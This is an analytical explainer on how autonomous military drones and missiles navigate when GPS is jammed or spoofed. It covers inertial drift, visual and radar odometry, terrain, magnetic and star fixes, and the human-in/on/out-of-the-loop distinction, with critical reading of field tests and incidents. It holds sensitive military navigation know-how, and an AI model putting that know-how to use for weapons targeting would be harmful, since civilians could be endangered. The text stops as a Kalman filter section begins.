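# Sensor fusion and navigation without GPS in autonomous military platforms, and the risks of reduced human control

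## What GPS jamming takes away from an autonomous platform

An autonomous military platform is an aircraft, boat, ground vehicle or missile that carries out at least part of its mission without continuous human direction. Most such platforms find their position using global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, and many also depend on a radio link to their operators. Armed forces now jam both the satellite signals and the radio links. Engineers have responded with sensor fusion, which combines readings from cameras, motion sensors and other onboard instruments into one estimate of where the platform is or what an object is. Sensor fusion makes a platform less dependent on outside signals, so the platform can also go further and do more before a person reviews its actions.

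The war in Ukraine has produced a well-documented case of what happens without that protection. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that four Ukrainian attack drones came down in Finland in the spring of 2026: three in late March, at Kouvola, at Luumäki and on lake ice in Parikkala, and one that turned up in Iitti in April. Ukraine was then attacking the Russian oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. All four carried explosives, and DW reported that police destroyed an unexploded warhead near Kouvola in a controlled detonation.

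On 9 September the Finnish police and Border Guard published their conclusion that strong GNSS jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, and that nobody had aimed them at Finland. Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* reports that the prosecutor found no grounds for criminal liability. Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său* reports that the investigators relied on technical examination, tracking data and information from other countries, including Ukraine. The parts of the statement quoted by Reuters do not identify who was responsible for the jamming, but Antena 3 attributes it to Russia.

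Once the satellite signal is gone, an aircraft that holds its heading but cannot measure its position drifts with the wind. A steady crosswind of 10 metres per second carries it 36 kilometres sideways in an hour.

### How a receiver finds position and time

Each navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up (*The Silent Dependency*, Small Wars Journal, 2026), so the delay is about 67 thousandths of a second. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small timing errors cause large errors in distance.

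The clock in an ordinary receiver is nowhere near accurate enough for this, so the receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i* it solves

ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the satellite's position, (x, y, z) the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. Four unknowns call for at least four satellites. The solution yields position and exact time together, and a jammer therefore takes both away together.

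GPS signals are easy to jam because they are weak after travelling so far. Radio power spreads over a growing sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer than the satellite. If it radiates the same power in the receiver's direction, its signal arrives a million times stronger. With a thousandth of that power, its signal is still a thousand times stronger. Receivers partly compensate by searching for the known code pattern in each satellite's signal, and some antennas suppress signals from a jammer's direction. Both measures mean that a jammer needs more power or must be closer, but neither makes the receiver immune.

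Height makes jamming worse for aircraft. Near the ground, terrain, vegetation and buildings quickly weaken interference. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, published by the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom, describes ground-level conditions in Finland as normal except near the eastern border and the coast of the eastern Gulf of Finland. Aircraft lack this shelter, and by the standard radio-horizon formula, a drone flying at 100 metres over flat ground has a radio line of sight to ground transmitters up to about 41 kilometres away. At 1,000 metres, the distance increases to about 130 kilometres.

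### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns the satellite signal in noise, so the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false satellite signal, so the receiver reports a wrong position or time. Ships encountered both in the first day of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) describes vessels at sea whose navigation systems placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land.

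A sensor turns something physical, such as a radio wave, light or acceleration, into a measurement. An estimate is the best value that software can calculate from the measurements it has, and its uncertainty is how far the true value is likely to lie from it. If a platform's estimated position is two hundred metres north of a bridge, the estimate is the same whether the uncertainty is five metres or five kilometres, but no commander should treat the two cases alike.

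When jamming blocks a GPS receiver, well-designed software can keep navigating with other sensors and report growing uncertainty about its position. Spoofing gives no such warning because the receiver keeps reporting positions. Unless another sensor reveals the error, the software reports a false position with low uncertainty. For a reviewer, spoofing is the more dangerous failure because every indicator on the operator's screen may look normal.

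The distinction also matters in assigning blame. Noise can make a drone lose its way, but steering it to a chosen place takes a false signal. After Ukrainian drones hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia in May 2026, a Ukrainian official claimed that Russia was steering drones this way, according to Höller (2026) in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. Russia accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. Each government has an interest in its own version. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), it was unclear whether Russia was redirecting drones in the March incidents or whether the incursions were a by-product of its defences. The Finnish finding of jamming does not settle what happened in Latvia.

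### The scale of interference

Counts from the Gulf show most clearly how suddenly interference can begin. The shipping intelligence firm Windward, whose figures Hunt reports, found disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 interference events on 655 vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, with daily events rising from 350 to 672 by 2 March. Each event typically lasted three to four hours, so affected vessels averaged roughly 8 to 11 hours of interference within a few days. The two firms evidently count differently, since the longer period has the smaller number of ships, and neither count is complete.

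Evidence from merchant ships does not translate directly to military platforms. Todd Humphreys, an engineering professor quoted in NewsX's *How GPS Jamming In The Gulf Is Proving To Be A Weapon* (2026), says many merchant ships still rely on a single civilian GPS signal in use since the 1990s, and most have no other satellite constellation to fall back on. A drone with a better receiver and antenna might fly through interference that disables a tanker's GPS, but it might also meet much stronger interference because it is the intended target.

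GPS interference is chronic around the Baltic. The National Land Survey of Finland reports a significant increase since 2022 and sees few ways to stop it at present. Traficom traces the interference in Finnish air and sea traffic to sources outside the country. It describes the effects as often short-lived, but has also linked such disruptions to near misses between vessels in the Gulf of Finland. Small Wars Journal reports that about 40 percent of European air traffic is affected and that Russian jamming and spoofing in the Nordic, Baltic and Arctic regions rose five- to tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Because the source is an opinion essay that does not define "affected", the upward trend is safer to rely on than the figures.

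Stray drones are a poor measure of jamming because drones can stray for other reasons. *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (ERR News, 2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace in 2026, six of which crashed. Herem listed human or technical error in a drone's settings, electronic interference, and physical damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. He also wrote that thousands of drones had attacked Russian targets near Estonia in the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the known strays amount to under 2 percent of that number, although Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. The incursions have continued. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports at least four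 across the Baltic states on the night before 11 November.

### Two links an adversary can cut

The satellite signal is one of two radio connections on which a remotely operated platform depends. It runs one way, from space to the receiver, and supplies position and time. The other is the link between the platform and its operator. It runs both ways, carrying video and status reports to the person and commands to the machine. (Some drones trail an optical fibre instead.)

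The satellite signal and the radio link can fail separately. If a small drone loses only the satellite signal, its operator may still see its video and steer by roads and rivers. If it loses only the radio link, it may still have an excellent estimate of its position, but nobody can see what is in front of it or call it back. STT's *Rajavartiolaitos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Finnish Border Guard described a drone, probably from Russia, that fell into the sea when its fuel ran out after control was lost. A broken radio link could explain the loss of control, but so could a mechanical fault.

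The effect of losing position depends on the platform's job. The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS*, which argues for more American spending on alternatives, describes three cases. A surveillance drone still collects pictures, but their locations become too vague to use. A supply vehicle stops. A loitering munition, which circles before it attacks, misses or strikes something near its target, and is the only one of the three whose navigation error could directly change who is killed.

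Products that help a platform cope with the loss of satellite navigation tend to help it cope with the loss of its control link too. One reason is that a force that jams satellite navigation usually jams control links as well, so a platform that can withstand only one kind of jamming gains little. Another is that the same hardware can serve both purposes. A camera that lets a drone navigate by tracking the ground can also track a vehicle if given different software. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian firms selling small modules, made up of a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that handle navigation, target recognition and the final approach to a target.

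The military gain appears to be large. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent and cut the number of drones per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures deserve some caution because the study draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers who want the technology to succeed. Still, they explain why a force under jamming would not wait to settle the questions about human control.

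The Belfer Center observes that as a platform moves from remote piloting towards full autonomy, it needs less capacity on the radio link but more precise and more frequent knowledge of its own position. Reducing a platform's reliance on the operator's radio therefore makes navigation errors more serious, and it also leaves the operator less able to notice them.

Whoever approves the system must ask whether, without the satellite signal, it will still reach the place or object a person chose, and whether, without the radio link, anyone can still change that choice. Accuracy data can answer the first question, at least in principle. Military Times reports that some of Ukraine's targets are up to 1,000 kilometres from its territory. At an assumed speed of 200 kilometres per hour, a drone would take five hours to fly that far, so the decision to attack would be at least five hours old when it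 arrived. Even perfect navigation would not protect civilians who had entered the target area during the flight.

### Navigating, identifying and deciding to use force

"Autonomous" is too coarse a word for these purposes, because designers can automate three functions separately: navigating, identifying objects and deciding to use force.

Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, explains in Dnes.bg's *Иранските дронове са евтини за производство, но и трудни за прихващане* that an Iranian Shahed drone can switch on its GPS receiver around take-off to establish its position, then fly on inertial navigation. This method adds up the drone's measured movements from that starting point. Jamming cannot affect these measurements, but small errors accumulate into drift, which may make the strike less accurate. When people enter fixed coordinates before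 launch, they choose the target and the drone navigates to it.

A drone can also identify targets autonomously without deciding whether to attack them. CSIS reports that software on Ukrainian drones recognises and locks on to military equipment at an average of 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. People still made the engagement decisions. An attack without soldiers on the ground is not necessarily autonomous either. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but operators controlled the machines manually from a distance.

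Deciding whether to use force takes more than identifying an object. When a Finnish F/A-18 pilot met one of the stray drones in March 2026, the air force identified it as a Ukrainian AN196. The pilot held fire to avoid collateral damage, according to The Standard's *Finland reports territorial violation by drones at least one from Ukraine*. An identification system could have supplied the drone's type, but whether to shoot it down over Finnish territory was a separate judgement.

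### Human in, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the sequence from sensing something to acting on it and checking the result. Three common phrases describe a person's place in the loop, and they differ in practice when the person is silent or unreachable.

| Arrangement | The person's role | If the person does nothing | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | No attack | Approval cannot arrive, so no attack |
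| Human on the loop | Can watch and stop the action | The attack goes ahead | Nobody can stop the attack, unless the platform's programming halts it |
| Human out of the loop | Can do neither | The attack goes ahead | No change |

A platform can have a person "in the loop" for attacks but "out of the loop" for navigation, so these terms mean little unless the function is specified.

People also use these terms more loosely than the table does. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop and explains that operators can override autonomous functions, but being able to stop a weapon on its own only puts the operator on the loop. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon can meet that definition even while an operator is watching and able to stop it. A reviewer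 who reads "human in the loop" in a proposal should therefore ask what the weapon does if the operator never responds.

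## Finding position without satellite signals

A platform that has lost GNSS can find its position in two ways. It can add up its movements from a known point, as a Shahed drone can, or compare something it senses, such as ground height or the angle of a star, with a map or catalogue. Adding up movements works almost anywhere, but the error grows along the way. A successful comparison gives a position fix that removes most of that error, but it requires something recognisable in the surroundings. A reviewer therefore needs to know how fast a platform's error grows and how far it must travel before its next fix.

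### Inertial navigation

An inertial measurement unit contains accelerometers, which measure acceleration along three axes, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation around them. Software uses the rotations to work out which way the platform is facing and which way is down. It then subtracts gravity from the measured acceleration, adds up the remainder over time to get velocity, and adds up velocity over time to get the distance and direction travelled.

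Because the software adds up twice, a small sensor error becomes a large position error. Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, its bias. After time *t* the calculated velocity is wrong by *b·t*. That false velocity starts at zero and grows steadily, so its average over the flight is half its final value, and the position error is

error = ½·b·t²

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity is about 0.0098 metres per second squared. After one minute the position error is ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After ten minutes it is ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 kilometres.

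Gyroscope errors can make the position error grow even faster. An accelerometer cannot tell gravity from a change of speed, so if the software is wrong about which way is down, it counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration. A tilt error of only 0.06 degrees has the same effect as the accelerometer bias in the example. If a gyroscope is wrong by a constant rate *w*, in radians per second, the tilt error keeps growing and the position error after *t* seconds is g·w·t³/6, where *g* is gravity. A gyroscope error of 10 degrees per hour gives a position error of about 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten. A one-minute test would not distinguish this gyroscope from the biased accelerometer, which produces about the same error in that time.

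Both formulas hold only for short flights, because they treat the Earth as flat. The Earth is round, so "down" points in a different direction at each place. Software that has placed the platform too far east therefore subtracts gravity at a slightly wrong angle, and the resulting false acceleration pushes the estimate back west. This makes the error from a constant accelerometer bias swing back and forth over about 84 minutes. For the bias above, ½bt² gives an error of 64 kilometres after an hour, while the round-Earth calculation gives about 8. The effect slows the growth of gyroscope errors but doesn't stop it. It doesn't correct calculated height, so platforms usually take height from an air-pressure sensor or a radar.

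Inertial navigation also carries any error in its starting point through the whole flight. A drone that takes its starting position from a spoofed GPS signal will miscalculate its later positions, even if it measures its movements correctly.

Drift is proportional to sensor bias, so sensors with a hundredth of the bias would reduce the ten-minute error in the example from 1.8 kilometres to 18 metres. This is why companies are developing quantum inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation through their effect on atoms. Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) describes a flight test of one such unit, made by the American firm AOSense, with three sensors that each measure acceleration and rotation along one axis. AOSense's president said it performed "much as we predicted", but this is the maker's judgement, and a reviewer would need a position error to assess the unit.

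### Visual-inertial and radar-inertial odometry

Odometry estimates movement from successive observations of the surroundings. In visual-inertial odometry, software picks out features in the camera image, such as the corner of a roof, and tracks them from frame to frame. *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation for a common version. The software uses inertial readings to predict where each feature should appear in the next image. It then uses the gap between the predicted and observed locations to correct its estimates of position, velocity and sensor bias. A Kalman filter sets the size of each correction.

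Cameras and inertial sensors compensate for each other's weaknesses. A small movement over nearby ground can look the same in a single camera's images as a large movement over distant ground, and accelerometers provide the scale needed to distinguish them. The camera images are used to continually estimate and correct the accelerometers' bias, so the position error no longer grows with the square of time.

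The position error still grows, because the software measures each stretch of ground only against the one before. Engineers usually state this error as a percentage of the distance flown. A drift of 1 percent means an error of 10 metres after 1 kilometre and 1 kilometre after 100 kilometres. Much of the drift can come from heading, since an aircraft with a one-degree heading error ends up 17 metres to the side for every kilometre flown, a drift of 1.7 percent. On a straight route, a drift of 0.5 percent allows a constant heading error of only about 0.3 degrees.

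The shape of the test route can make such figures misleadingly good. If an aircraft flies out and back with the same constant heading error, the sideways errors cancel and the final position looks accurate, even though the estimate was far off at the turning point. A reviewer should ask for the largest error along the route as well as the error at the end.

Performance also depends on what the camera can see. D'Angelo and colleagues study inspection drones in tunnels, shafts and tanks, where bare or repetitive walls give the software too little to track and leave it relying on inertial readings. Their drone creates its own landmarks by dropping markers on the floor or dabbing marks on the walls with a sponge. In corridor experiments with five runs per configuration, this cut the typical position error by about 35 percent. An external motion-capture system controlled the flights, so the experiments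 do not show that the drone could have flown safely using the improved estimates. An attack drone will not stop to mark walls, but the result shows how much the surroundings alone can change the accuracy of the same equipment.

Cameras also fail in darkness, glare, fog and smoke, and when sharp turns blur the image. Michalczyk (2025) notes in *Radar-Inertial Odometry for Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* that fog and smoke also impair laser scanners (lidar). He instead uses a small radar, whose radio waves pass through most of what obscures a camera's view. The radar measures the distance to points around the drone and uses the change in frequency of the returning waves to measure how fast the drone is moving towards or away from them. A single camera cannot measure speed directly.

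Small radars return sparse, noisy points and measure direction poorly, so Michalczyk's software relies mainly on the radar's distance and speed measurements. A radar also has to transmit, which can reveal the platform to an enemy listening for its signals. Radar-inertial odometry also drifts, because it only adds up movement.

### Odometry over the sea

Navigating by camera is hard over open water because the features the camera tracks are moving. If an aircraft flies at 30 metres per second and its software treats a wave pattern moving at 1 metre per second as fixed ground, the measured speed is wrong by about 3 percent.

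In 2026, the US Naval Postgraduate School and the firm Rhoman Aerospace tested navigation without GPS in flights near San Clemente Island, off California. According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, they fitted Rhoman's visual-inertial system, AltNav, to a ScanEagle surveillance drone. The drone spent six hours in the air a few kilometres from land and flew set routes at various heights. The researchers simulated the loss of both GPS and the link to the ground station. AltNav then estimated the drone's position, and the school's autonomy software used that estimate to continue the planned mission. The researchers could still supervise the aircraft and intervene in an emergency.

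Rhoman, the developer, says the drift was less than 0.5 percent of the distance flown and that it adapted its software to moving water. Chip.pl notes that the published account leaves out how much of the six hours the drone spent under simulated jamming. At an assumed 30 metres per second, the drone would cover 648 kilometres in six hours, and a 0.5 percent drift would be 3.2 kilometres. In half an hour of simulated jamming, it would cover 54 kilometres, and the same rate of drift would be 270 metres. Either test could support the 0.5 percent figure, but the shorter one would provide little evidence of accuracy on a long mission.

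The developers also gave no detailed results for night flights, heavy rain or rough seas. They plan to test a larger drone, the JUMP 20, in a wider range of weather and sea conditions. Until they publish those results, the flights are good evidence that the method can work over water near a coast, but they don't reliably show how often it will.

### Matching terrain height

Terrain matching finds position by comparing the shape of the ground below with a stored elevation map. During the Cold War, American engineers developed an automatic version for cruise missiles called TERCOM (terrain contour matching). The Tomahawk, which entered service in the 1980s, used it before the GPS constellation was complete. The missile flew on inertial navigation between selected map areas and took a position fix in each.

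A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and an air-pressure sensor gives its height above sea level. Subtracting the first from the second gives the elevation of the ground. The missile collects a series of these elevations as it flies, and the software looks for the stored profile that fits them best. A simple measure of fit is the average size of the differences between the measured and stored elevations.

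Suppose the measured heights are 119, 131, 151 and 146 metres, and the map offers three possible tracks.

| Stored profile | Heights (m) | Differences from measured heights (m) | Mean difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 135, 150, 140 | 1, 4, 1, 6 | 3 |
| B | 118, 130, 152, 147 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| C | 160, 150, 120, 110 | 41, 19, 31, 36 | 31.75 |

Profile B has the smallest mean difference, so the software places the missile on track B. It can safely rule out C, but choosing B over A depends on accurate readings. If the second reading were 134 instead of 131 and the fourth 142 instead of 146, A's mean difference would be 1.25 and B's 2.75, so errors of 3 and 4 metres would make the software place the missile on the wrong track. Real systems use longer profiles because each added point makes a chance match less likely.

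An error in the air-pressure reading shifts every height by the same amount. If all four original readings were 20 metres too high, A would score 20.5 and B 20, almost a tie. Comparing the changes from point to point avoids this problem, because a constant shift doesn't affect them. The measured heights change by +12, +20 and −5 metres, compared with +12, +22 and −5 for B and +15, +15 and −10 for A.

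Terrain matching cannot determine position over flat ground. If the land is at 50 metres everywhere, every stored profile is 50, 50, 50, 50. Sensor readings of 50, 51, 50 and 49 then have the same mean difference of 0.5 metres from every possible track, so even accurate measurements cannot identify the right one. The sea surface presents the same problem, and waves and tides add height changes that no map contains. A long, even slope is only partly useful, because the heights show how far up the slope the platform is but not where it is across it.

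Software that always accepts the lowest score can make this worse. On flat land, small map errors will give one track a slightly better score by chance, and the software will report a fix that the terrain doesn't support. The risk also rises with the drift since the last fix, because the software has to search more positions and will find more lookalikes. With an uncertainty of 1.8 kilometres in every direction, it must search a square 3.6 kilometres across, which holds about 1,300 possible positions at a spacing of 100 metres.

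### The SPRIN-D challenge

The German innovation agency SPRIN-D ran a competition that tested these methods under conditions the teams did not control. Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025), in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, describe the rules and their own winning entry from the Czech Technical University in Prague. Drones weighing less than 25 kilograms had to follow a 9-kilometre course at Erding airbase in Bavaria without GNSS. They had to stay within 25 metres of the ground, autonomously avoid trees and buildings, and find waypoints marked with red flags. The organisers banned reconnaissance flights and gave teams a paper map of the waypoints, accurate to about 20 metres, half an hour before the start. Each team then had two hours.

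Nine European teams took part, and only three flew autonomously for more than 100 metres. Most teams struggled to get reliable odometry on the drone. Two of the three that passed 100 metres accumulated so much drift that they reached at most two waypoints each.

The Prague drone combined visual-inertial odometry with a form of terrain matching. Its lidar built a height map of the surrounding 30 to 60 metres, and the software kept only height changes of more than 5 metres, which mark trees and buildings but not vehicles or bushes. It compared those outlines with public elevation data. To estimate the drone's position, the software maintained many candidate positions, moved them all according to the odometry and favoured those that matched the map. When candidates formed separate groups around similar-looking places, the software chose the largest group.

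The table lists the team's six competition flights. The errors are root mean square errors, which measure the typical error over a whole flight and give extra weight to large errors.

| Flight length (m) | Surroundings | Odometry alone (m) | With map matching (m) | Reason the flight ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 939 | Urban | 31 | 10 | Test finished |
| 1,023 | Urban | 27 | 6 | Software issue |
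| 872 | Urban and open field | 14 | 11 | Low battery |
| 1,256 | Forest | 53 | 7 | Hardware fault |
| 1,371 | Forest | 8 | 9 | Low battery |
| 939 | Urban and open field | 9 | 11 | Low battery |

Map matching reduced the error most where odometry was worst, and made little difference or slightly increased the error where odometry was already good. Its main benefit was keeping the error to 11 metres or less on every flight. The error from odometry alone ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 percent of the distance flown, even with the same drone at the same site. A drift percentage from one favourable flight is therefore weak evidence of how odometry will perform on others.

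The rules excluded GNSS, so the team had no exact record of its drone's routes. It reconstructed them by hand, correcting the odometry wherever the footage showed a place it could locate to within 5 metres. That uncertainty is large relative to the reported errors of 6 to 11 metres. The first and last flights also have the same recorded length and duration, which may be a copying error. Two earlier test flights with GNSS as a reference provide stronger evidence, although they covered only 830 and 495 metres. In the shorter one, the team deliberately started the software 32 metres from its true position, and the error shrank to about 4 metres by the end.

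No flight came close to 9 kilometres. Werner and colleagues say that batteries, not drift, ended the three flights of more than a kilometre, but their table lists a low battery for only one of them, and a software issue and a hardware fault for the other two. The drone detected flags at 11 of the 13 waypoints recorded for the six flights. In places its compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees, enough to send a drone about 500 metres off course in a kilometre if uncorrected. Map matching could correct this error only where there were enough trees or buildings, and over open fields the drone relied mostly on odometry.

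### Matching camera images

Software can also estimate a platform's position by matching a camera's view of the ground with stored satellite or aerial images. This works best from well above the ground, where the two views are similar. Werner and colleagues report that some SPRIN-D teams tried it below 25 metres and found it highly unreliable. At that height, a drone's camera captures walls and the sides of trees, while the stored images show roofs and treetops.

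The match also depends on light, weather and the age of the stored images. Cloud hides the ground, snow covers the features used for matching, and bombardment can destroy them. Images of open sea cannot provide a position fix because the surface has no permanent features. A platform crossing water may therefore have to fly on odometry or inertial navigation until it reaches the far coast, where an image match could correct the accumulated drift.

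Cameras can also measure position relative to an object instead of the Earth. A drone needs this to land on a ship, since even a perfect map position doesn't show where the deck has moved. On 14 October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot. According to the Navy's statement in Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*, the drone's camera recognises the ship's shape while its software predicts how the deck will move.

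The new method could require much less equipment because all the sensing takes place on the aircraft. The Navy says that drone landings normally require radar systems costing millions of dollars and changes to the ship that can take months. According to TechRadar's *US Navy flies pilotless drone onto pitching ship in GPS-jammed test*, a Fire Scout helicopter drone used radar on the ship to land on the USS Nashville in 2006.

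The Navy has published little evidence about the drone landing. As The Vanguard USA's *Navy drone lands on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot* points out, it did not identify the aircraft or the ship, or give the date of the test. Its statement also omits the number of landings and failed approaches, the sea state and the touchdown error. The Navy says the drone can land "even when satellite navigation is jammed or unavailable", but does not say whether anyone jammed the signal during the test. Engineers first tried the software indoors on a small drone above a scale model of a patrol craft. Operational testing is still to come.

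The landing also does not show that a drone could find the ship from far away. The camera can guide the drone only once the ship is in view, so the drone must first get close enough by other means. If its position estimate had drifted by 3 kilometres on the way back, or the ship had changed course without the drone receiving an update, the drone would have to search.

### Magnetic anomalies

Rocks in the Earth's crust strengthen or weaken the magnetic field above them, usually by well under 1 percent. These magnetic anomalies form a pattern that software can match to a map, much as it matches terrain heights. The method can work at night, in cloud, and over flat land or the sea. Jamming it from a distance is impractical because a magnet's field falls with the cube of distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at ten times the range.

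Magnetic navigation needs a very sensitive sensor and an accurate map of the magnetic anomalies caused by rocks. These anomalies weaken with height and over deep water because the rocks are further away. The aircraft's own metal, motors and wiring also disturb the reading. Solar activity changes the total field from hour to hour, sometimes by more than the anomaly itself, so claims that the signal is constant apply only to the part of the field that comes from the rocks.

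The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and the manufacturer Honeywell tested such a system in June 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* that an Embraer 170 jet flew over the Pacific from Puget Sound to southern Alaska and back. A quantum sensor measured the magnetic field, and the pilots followed the results on tablets. The unit said that after 4 hours and 23 minutes without GPS, the system had improved position accuracy by 89 percent compared with "traditional backup navigation methods".

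The unit gave no error in metres, so the percentage does not show how accurate the system was. If an 89 percent improvement means that 11 percent of the error remained, a backup error of 10 kilometres would leave 1.1 kilometres, and a backup error of 1 kilometre would leave 110 metres. The percentage also depends on which methods the system was compared with. Airforce Technology's *US DIU quantum sensing flight test advances GPS-free aircraft navigation* lists radar mapping and visual cues among the older methods, and these have few features to detect over open ocean. It is easier to outperform them there than to outperform a good inertial system with recent position fixes.

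In an earlier campaign, Airbus's innovation centre Acubed and the firm SandboxAQ tested magnetic navigation during 150 hours of flights between 200 airports across the continental United States. Acubed's *Magnetic Navigation at Scale* reports a best accuracy of less than 74 metres, over rugged ground in California. Notebookcheck's *Quantum-based MagNav delivers FAA-grade positioning without satellites* gives a more representative result for the campaign, with an error within 0.34 miles (about 550 metres) 64 percent of the time. The system stayed within the 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) that American aviation rules require on this kind of route, but that limit is meant to keep airliners safely apart at cruising height and is far too loose for guiding a weapon to a target.

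Small drones pose a further problem because the sensor sits close to the motors, which interfere with its readings. SandboxAQ claims to have removed this interference in real time on a drone and to have installed the system in less than an hour, according to Quantum Computing Report. Quick installation is not evidence of accuracy, and results from a large jet do not apply to a small drone, where the sensor picks up more noise. Honeywell and the Defense Innovation Unit planned to fly their system later in 2026 on another large aircraft, the C-17 military transport.

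### Stars and other radio signals

The Air Force Test Center's *MagNav Project Successfully Demonstrates Real-Time Magnetic Navigation* lists cameras, magnetism, stars and "signals of opportunity" as ways to reduce American forces' dependence on GPS. Signals of opportunity are radio signals transmitted for another purpose, such as broadcasting or communication.

To navigate by the stars, a platform measures the angle between known stars and the local vertical. It can calculate latitude from these angles alone, but it also needs the time to calculate longitude, because the Earth rotates. At the equator, a clock error of one second shifts the calculated position by about 465 metres. When jamming blocks GPS time, the platform therefore has to rely on an onboard clock, though even a modest one can stay accurate enough for a flight of several hours.

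To find its position from the stars, a platform must also know which way is vertical, which is harder to measure than the direction of the stars. An error of a hundredth of a degree in the vertical moves the position by about 1.1 kilometres. If the platform uses accelerometers to find the vertical, a bias of one thousandth of gravity moves the position by 6.4 kilometres. Stars are much more useful for correcting heading, because a camera that recognises a few of them can measure very precisely which way the platform points. This reduces the sideways drift of other navigation methods. Cloud blocks the view, and daylight makes all but the brightest stars difficult to detect, so the method suits aircraft flying above the weather better than small drones near the ground.

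Radio fixes work much like GNSS, although some receivers use the differences between travel times, or the change in a signal's frequency as the platform moves. Many of the signals they use are much stronger than GPS signals. A communications satellite orbiting at 550 kilometres is about 36 times closer than a GPS satellite. If it radiates the same power towards the receiver, its signal arrives about 1,300 times stronger, and a jammer needs that much more power to drown it out.

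The receiver still depends on transmitters that other people control. Owners can switch off their stations or change the signal, and an enemy can destroy a mast or imitate its transmissions. Television and telephone masts are scarce at sea, and terrain blocks their signals at low altitude. Most of these transmitters were not designed for navigation, so their clocks may not be synchronized, causing errors in the measured distances. According to Harper, Honeywell designed its wider navigation system to combine signals from low-orbit satellites with magnetic readings and camera images.

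### How the methods compare

The methods fail under different conditions, and those conditions matter more to a reviewer than the methods' best results. A drone that uses the same camera for odometry and map matching loses both in fog, even if its brochure lists them as separate navigation methods.

| Method | What it needs | What happens to the error | Where it fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
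| Inertial navigation | A correct starting position, speed and heading | Grows with time | Long flights without a fix |
| Visual-inertial odometry | Light and fixed, varied features in view | Grows mainly with distance | Darkness, fog, smoke, bare surfaces, moving water |
| Radar-inertial odometry | Surroundings that reflect radar | Grows mainly with distance | Few reflecting objects; transmissions can reveal the platform |
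| Terrain height | An elevation map and uneven ground or tall objects | A good match removes most drift | Flat land, sea, even slopes, lookalike terrain |
| Camera against stored images | Recent images and a similar viewpoint | A good match removes most drift | Very low flight, cloud, snow, destroyed landmarks, sea |
| Camera on a ship | A recognisable ship in view | Shrinks as the drone approaches, but only relative to the ship | Ship out of sight, poor visibility |
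| Magnetic anomalies | A magnetic map and a sensor corrected for the platform's own field | Repeated matches limit drift | Great height, deep water, poor maps, interference from motors |
| Stars | Clear sky, accurate time and a precise vertical | Each sighting limits position and heading error | Cloud, daylight, errors in the vertical |
| Other radio signals | Several transmitters at known positions | Each fix limits drift | Jamming, spoofing, switched-off transmitters, remote areas |

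## Combining sensors and rejecting false readings

A platform that uses several of these methods gets several position estimates, which rarely agree. Most navigation software combines them with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter gives more weight to sources with smaller expected errors. If those expected errors are wrong, the combined estimate is less accurate, and a false reading with a small expected error can pull it far from the true position.

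### The Kalman filter step by step

The filter describes each error by its standard deviation, σ, which measures the error's typical size. If errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of them are smaller than one σ and about 95 percent are smaller than two. Filters calculate with the square of σ, called the variance, because unrelated errors can be combined by adding their variances but not by adding their standard deviations.

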